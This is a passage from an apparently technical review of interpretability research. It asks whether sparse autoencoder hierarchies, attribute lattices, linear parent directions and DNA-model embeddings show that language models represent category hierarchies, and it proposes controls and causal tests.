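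In Peter and Søgaard's nested SAEs, the general latents were the easiest to interpret. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.74 for the innermost latents and 0.57 for the outermost. When they kept only part of each dictionary, the nested SAE reconstructed the activation vectors better than the ordinary SAE, even though they had first sorted the ordinary SAE's latents by average squared activation. So the nested SAE's first latents are a better summary than a selection made after training, but this doesn't show that they are the parents of the later ones.

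### Would these methods find a tree in anything?

Luo and colleagues' linking rule gives a parent to 80% of the latents below the top level, however weak the matches are, so it would produce a forest from almost any set of dictionaries. When a child latent was active, its parent was also active 77% of the time on Gemma-2-2B but only 35% of the time on Qwen3-4B. The method produced a forest for both models.

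They compared this with trees built from separately trained SAEs, using the same linking rule. On Gemma-2-2B, parents in those trees were active 66% of the time that their children were, so most of the agreement does not depend on training the dictionaries as a forest. But latents with similar encoder vectors tend to be active on the same inputs, and some pairs may be nearly the same latent in two dictionaries, like the close matches that Peng and colleagues found.

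Another of their experiments suggests that latents adapt to the tree they are given. The researchers measured the mismatch between when a parent was active and when at least one of its children was, which was 36.1 for the separately trained SAEs and 21.3 for the forest. When they fixed the links early in training, the mismatch was 24.2, so about 80% of the improvement remained. Luo and colleagues conclude that the links and the latents need to develop together, but the result also shows that training can produce much of the agreement around links chosen early. Those links were still based on similarity between encoder vectors, so random links would be a stricter control, but the study does not report one.

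They also asked a language model whether pairs of latents had a parent-child relationship, and it accepted more pairs from the forest than from the separately trained SAEs. However, the question did not specify which latent was supposed to be the parent, so the model could accept a pair with the roles reversed.

Cao and colleagues scored pairs from each design by whether the parent and child directions were both among the five best matches for the child's probe. Tree SAEs did best, but their training encourages this. In ordinary top-k SAEs, pairs that did better on the activity test also tended to do better on the reconstruction condition. This result is more informative because their training rewards neither condition, so some related pairs do arise without a tree.

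The shape of the tree is even weaker evidence. During training, Tree SAE moves inactive children to parents that are active on inputs with a large total error. A latent can therefore get many children because it is common or hard to reconstruct, even if its concept has few natural subdivisions. Each latent also has only one parent, so the tree cannot place "dog" under both "canine" and "domestic animal". When Bussmann and colleagues traced latents across ordinary SAEs of different sizes, many had several possible parents, as Bricken and colleagues had also found. Bussmann's team kept only the strongest link to simplify the display.

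Matryoshka SAEs are less open to the objection because their loss favours an order from general to specific without assigning any links. Tests on artificial trees by Bussmann and colleagues and by Costa and colleagues also show that their designs can recover a hierarchy when one exists, but not what happens when there is none.

Bussmann and colleagues also tested nested SAEs on models trained only on chess or Othello, where researchers already know many of the relevant features. The nested SAEs had no clear advantage and did slightly worse than other designs at high L0. A more direct control would be to train each design on activation vectors from a model with shuffled weights, as Bricken and colleagues did for ordinary SAEs. If the shuffled model produced trees that were almost as coherent, most of the hierarchy would have to come from the method or the text.

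## What a model shares between close relatives, and whether it uses it

Even a tree that passed the shuffled-model test would describe the latents of a dictionary. It would not show what related concepts have in common inside the model. Suppose a researcher finds that the vectors for "dog" and "wolf" are close, with the cosine of 2/3 from the earlier example. The model may represent both animals as canines, but the same cosine can arise with no "canine" part at all:

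- dog = predator + furry + dog-specific part
- wolf = predator + furry + wolf-specific part
- eagle = predator + feathered + eagle-specific part

If the parts again have length 1 and are at right angles, dog and wolf have a cosine of 2/3, and dog and eagle have a cosine of 1/3, as before. The two constructions give different cosines for dog and polar bear. A polar bear is a furry predator but not a canine, so its cosine with dog is 2/3 if the vectors consist of attributes and 1/3 if they consist of categories.

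### Four explanations of similarity

The vectors for "dog" and "wolf" may be close because the two animals share a category or attributes. They may also be close because the two words appear near the same words in text, as Nava and Wyart argue, or because both lead the model to predict similar next words, which is how Bricken and colleagues explained many clusters of features.

All four explanations can be true at once. Canines share attributes because they are related, writers mention those attributes, and the attributes affect which words come next. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need cases where they predict different results.

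| Explanation | A pair that helps to test it | An experiment on the model |
|---|---|---|
| shared parent | penguin and hummingbird, which are both birds but live very differently | change the parent and see whether the model's other inferences follow |
| shared attributes | dolphin and shark, which look alike but are not close relatives | remove the attribute directions and see whether the similarity disappears |
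| similar contexts in text | "salt" and "sodium chloride", which name one substance in different kinds of text | retrain on text with different word statistics |
| similar next words | "dog" and "dogs", which share most contexts but take different verbs | swap the vectors and compare the predictions |

A cosine also gives most weight to whatever makes up most of a vector's length, which may hardly affect the output. Shi and colleagues describe how Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into a part aligned with words the model is ready to express and a remainder. The first part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance. In a task about categories, swapping this part for another concept's put that concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. The vectors for dog and wolf could therefore have a high cosine because of parts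 that matter little to the task.

### Inferring categories from attributes

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) starts from attributes. It borrows from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that defines a concept by a set of objects and the attributes they all share. Adding an attribute narrows the concept. For example, birds have feathers and lay eggs, and adding "can hunt" leaves birds of prey. The concepts form a lattice, in which any two have a most specific concept that covers both (their join) and a most general concept that falls under both (their meet). Unlike a tree, a lattice allows a concept to have several parents.

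Xiong tested the idea on five areas of WordNet, including one with 7,342 animal concepts. Xiong used GPT-4o to propose 100 attributes for the animals, such as "can fly" and "has fur", and to label every animal for each attribute. The vector for an animal was its last-layer activation averaged over all tokens and synonyms, so "German shepherd" and "Alsatian" contributed to the same vector.

To estimate the direction for an attribute $m$, Xiong compared objects that have it with objects that lack it:

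$$d_m = (\Sigma_+ + \Sigma_- + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average vectors of the two groups, and $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are their covariance matrices. The term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable. Like Park and colleagues' estimator, this method is a form of linear discriminant analysis. An object counts as having the attribute if its projection onto $d_m$ lies above the midpoint between the two groups' average projections.

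This rule recovered GPT-4o's labels for animals with F1 scores of 82–83% in three models with 7–8 billion parameters. Random directions scored about 45%. For events, such as types of competition or accident, the rule scored 70–72%.

But a direction that predicts "has fur" could largely detect mammals rather than fur, since most furry animals are mammals. Testing it on mammals without fur, such as dolphins and whales, would show which property it follows. The labels also come from GPT-4o, so they reflect a language model's associations, not an independent record of which animals have fur.

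To infer "is a kind of", Xiong lists how strongly each concept projects onto every attribute direction and scales this profile, $\pi$, to length 1. The score for "A is a kind of B" is

$$\frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\,\sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))}, \qquad \phi(x) = \log(1+e^x).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns A's value for an attribute into a number between 0 and 1, and $\phi$ gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B. The score is therefore high if A has the attributes that are typical of B.

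Suppose there are only three attributes: eating meat, having fur and barking. "Dog" has all three equally, while "canine" has the first two equally and is neutral on barking. The score is 0.64 for "a dog is a kind of canine" and 0.61 for "a canine is a kind of dog", so the correct statement scores higher. But "polar bear" would have the same profile as "canine", so the score would not show that polar bears belong to another family. Adding an attribute that distinguishes canines from bears could separate the two.

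For animals, the inferred relations matched WordNet with F1 scores of 72–77%, compared with 63–67% for a simpler method based on average vectors. For plants in Mistral 7B, however, the simpler method did better, at 60.5% against 57.1%.

Xiong then looked for the words that best fit the join of "dog" and "wolf". The best fit was "predator", followed by "animal" and "canine". "Predator" describes how an animal feeds, so it also covers eagles and sharks. The method compares attributes and has no separate record of ancestry, so a word that fits the combined profile ranks highly whether it names a biological family, a diet or a way of life.

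The formula for the join adds to the problem. In the underlying theory, a join keeps only the attributes that both concepts share, but the experiment's formula takes the larger of the two values for each attribute, so an attribute of either animal can count. This fits the rest of the list, which includes both "wild" and "pet". The meet of dog and wolf is also odd, since its top words are "dog", "hound" and "puppy", none of which is a kind of wolf.

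The study shows that attributes can be read from these vectors and predict many category relations. It did not intervene on the models, so it can't show whether they use the attributes to classify a dog as a canine.

### Maps from specific to general concepts

Sakata and colleagues derived their directions from the model's own computation. In the prompt "Tokyo is part of", let $s$ be the vector for "Tokyo" in an earlier layer and $o$ the vector for its parent, "Japan", in a later one. The layers in between compute a complicated function of $s$. The researchers approximated it by measuring how small changes to $s$ affect $o$, and averaged the result over many examples to obtain a linear map:

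$$o \approx W s + b, \qquad v = W^{\dagger}(o - b).$$

The second formula inverts the map, using only its strongest components. It turns the vector for "Japan" into a direction $v$ in the space of city vectors that represents "part of Japan". To find a city's country, the researchers choose the country whose direction has the largest dot product with the city's vector.

They fitted separate maps for five domains (locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics) and for each level within a domain. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They used only relations that the model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice test.

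Averaged over the domains, the directions identified the right parent 75% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with them made the new parent more likely than the old one 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. It made the new parent the top answer 31% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the correct answers among concepts at the same level, the readout's accuracy fell below 2% in all four models. So the directions carry information about particular parents, not just about how general a concept is.

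Some errors seem to come from similarity. The readout correctly classed dolphins as cetaceans, but at the next level up it classed them as fish instead of mammals.

Qwen3 14B showed the clearest gap between storing and using this information. On examples that all four models had answered correctly, the readout was right 58–90% of the time, depending on the domain, while steering succeeded only 12–55% of the time. The model may use the information in a way that these directions don't capture, or may hardly use it for this task.

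The directions that work for steering also differ between domains. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single map for all domains and levels still had 66% accuracy as a readout, but steering success fell from 56% to 36%. Using one map per domain raised it to 51%, while using one map per level, shared across domains, raised it to only 38%. So the model does not seem to use one general "parent" direction for cities, athletes and animals. Within a domain, readout and steering both worked best with about 150–250 dimensions.

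Sakata and colleagues nevertheless found that the domains have a similar layout. They used persistent homology, which grows a ball around every point and records when groups of points merge and when loops appear or disappear. This method can compare domains even though no city corresponds to a particular athlete. The average distance between the records was 1.88 for pairs of domains and 4.87 between a domain and a baseline of random vectors or ordinary text. But the records don't show which point is the parent of which, so two domains could match on this measure even if their parents lay in different places relative to their children.

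The best evidence that these directions belong to a hierarchy is still the earlier finding that editing a place's parent also affects the model's answers about its higher ancestors. Across all domains, 30–45% of the predictions that should have changed did change, depending on the model. These edits test the shared-parent explanation more directly than cosine similarity does. However, every question was about the hierarchy itself, so the experiments don't show that a model uses "canine" to work out anything else about a wolf.

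### Do dogs inherit what is true of mammals?

If a model learns that all mammals have some new property, it should conclude that dogs have it too. Psychologists call this property inheritance, and they disagree about whether people do it by looking up the category or by judging how similar the two concepts are. Sloman (1998) found that people extended a property of birds more readily to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds.

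In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested this on four models with 2–9 billion parameters. They used a made-up word for the property, as in "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?", so the models could not rely on known facts about it.

The design separates category membership from similarity. Half of the 4,032 pairs combined a category with one of its members, and half combined a category with a non-member. Both halves included similar and dissimilar pairs. One measure of similarity came from people's judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. It rated bees as more similar to "bird" (0.92) than penguins were (0.82). A model that relies on similarity alone should extend a property of birds to bees more readily than to penguins.

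With this measure, the models' answers agreed with category membership for 79–85% of the pairs, where chance is 50%. They usually favoured "yes" for members even when the two nouns were dissimilar, but their preference for "yes" also correlated with similarity (0.59–0.68). When the property in the question differed from the one in the premise, the models correctly preferred "no" in 83–98% of cases, so they were not simply answering "yes" whenever two nouns were related.

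The researchers then looked for the part of the activation vector that carries the judgement "B is a kind of A". They used distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the coordinates and then swaps a few of the new coordinates between two prompts. For example, the model should answer "no" when asked whether an orchid is a kind of bird. If the swapped part carries the judgement, inserting its value from a prompt about robins and birds should change that answer to "yes".

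On a balanced set of pairs, the best swaps had the predicted result 80–85% of the time. On the difficult pairs, which were either related but dissimilar or similar but unrelated, this fell to 63–67%. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that category and similarity are entangled in the models' representations.

This drop could also mean that the swapped part carries the model's answer, whether right or wrong. On balanced pairs, the swaps succeeded almost exactly as often as the models answered correctly without intervention. The answer would still depend on similarity, but the model could represent category and similarity separately at an earlier stage and then combine them.

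The most effective swaps were also at the last token of the second noun, after the model had read both nouns. They affected a judgement about the pair, so they don't show that the vector for "robin" contains a "bird" part. A more precise experiment, which neither study ran, would combine the two by using Sakata and colleagues' directions to change the parent of "penguin" from bird to fish, then asking whether penguins inherit a new property from birds.

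The kind of property may matter too. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that people expect bears and whales to share anatomy because both are mammals, but might expect tigers and eagles to share hunting behaviour. A model could likewise use "canine" for questions about a wolf's anatomy and "predator" for questions about how it hunts. The word "daxable" doesn't indicate which kind of property it refers to.

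### A tree of species in a DNA model

The evolutionary tree is a hierarchy that does not depend on how people use words. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, learned to predict DNA sequences from all domains of life. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* examines whether the model's representations of closely related species are near each other.

The researchers used more than 2,400 species of bacteria and measured the evolutionary distance between them from mutations in 120 genes. They sampled random stretches covering about 5% of each genome and averaged the activations for each species. Comparing the same gene in two species instead would have been misleading, because nearly identical inputs produce similar activations in any model.

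They then trained a linear map to a smaller space in which the angles between species should match their evolutionary distances. With ten dimensions, the correlation between angles and distances was 0.98. It was still about 0.9 for whole branches of the tree left out of training, so the map had learned more than the positions of individual species. This space accounted for about 70% of the variance in the species' vectors.

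The model could produce this result without representing common ancestors. Related bacteria have similar patterns in their DNA, such as how often they use particular three-letter codes for the same amino acid. Goodfire found that the frequencies of combinations of up to four DNA letters predicted positions in the ten-dimensional space with a correlation of about 0.9. Goodfire also suggests that close relatives have similar vectors because the model must make similar predictions for them. Both points fit the explanations by context and by next words, with DNA letters in place of words.

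Distances can also match well when the trees differ, so a stricter comparison would build a tree from the vectors alone and check whether it branches in the same places as the evolutionary tree. To test whether Evo 2 uses the arrangement, one could move a sequence's vector towards another species and check whether the predicted DNA takes on patterns typical of that species.

### Whether split latents do different things

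Feature splitting raises the same problem. If one canine latent splits into a dog latent and a wolf latent, the model uses the distinction only if the two latents affect its behaviour differently. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a hypothetical counterexample, in which an SAE has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but the model's behaviour depends only on punctuation in general.

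The causal standard requires each narrow latent to have its own effect when researchers ablate it or steer with it. In their 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues found no study that meets this standard for one well-known split. In that split, an SAE for GPT-2 small spread a simple two-valued property, the position of a name in a sentence, over at least ten latents. These latents were active on small, mostly separate sets of prompts and had no obvious meaning.

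Ablation alone would not show whether the ten latents carry different information. Removing a latent has no effect on prompts where it is inactive, so ablating each of the ten would change the output on different prompts even if they all carried the same information. A fairer test would add each latent's direction to the model's activations on the same prompts, at the same strength, and compare the results.

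Ablation can also miss real effects. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that models adopt, found in a preliminary check that ablating one latent rarely changed a behaviour known to depend on it. Other latents may carry the same information, so the study steered in both directions instead. But the effect of steering with a latent can vary with context, a problem that *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines. Two latents should therefore count as distinct only if their effects differ from each other by more than each latent's own effect varies across contexts.

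Close relatives are especially hard to separate because their vectors have mostly the same effects. In the original dog and wolf example, adding the whole dog vector to the context vector raises the score of "dog" by 3 and "wolf" by 2. Adding only the dog-specific part raises "dog" by 1 and leaves "wolf" unchanged. A researcher who steers with the whole vector will therefore mostly see the effect of the shared parts.

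The closest test so far, by Zhang, has this difficulty. Parent and child directions raised the parent category's score equally, which is what one would expect if the child direction contains the parent. In the example, adding either "dog" or "canine" likewise raises the score of "canine" by 2. Zhang proposes removing the overlap between the two directions before steering. One could then check whether the rest of the child direction favours the child over its siblings. Zhang also found that removing the parent direction lowered the category's score by only 0.009, about a sixth of the rise from adding it. The steering result shows that the direction can influence Pythia, but the ablation result is little evidence that Pythia relies on it in ordinary text.

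The SAE in *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) can give a latent several parents, and it accepts a child only if adding the child reconstructs activation vectors better than the parents do alone. One latent for "appellant" has three parents: one for appeals in court, one for forms of the word "appeal" and one for the parties to a lawsuit. The child was active on 484 tokens and all three parents were active together on 448, with 442 tokens in common. Adding the child removed a further 6% of the error that there would be with no reconstruction.

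The child is thus almost equivalent to its parents combined, like the "blue square" latent in the earlier example. The extra 6% shows that the child adds something to the reconstruction, but the model may not use what it adds.

Shen and colleagues did test causal effects for first letters. Ablating the main latent for a letter lowered that letter's score by an average of 3.91, compared with 3.23 in an ordinary SAE. Adding the latent also had a larger effect than in the ordinary SAE. As with the earlier ablation of the "short" latent, this shows that the model uses information about the letter. But each test changed only the main latent for one letter, so the results do not show whether two latents from the same split have different effects.
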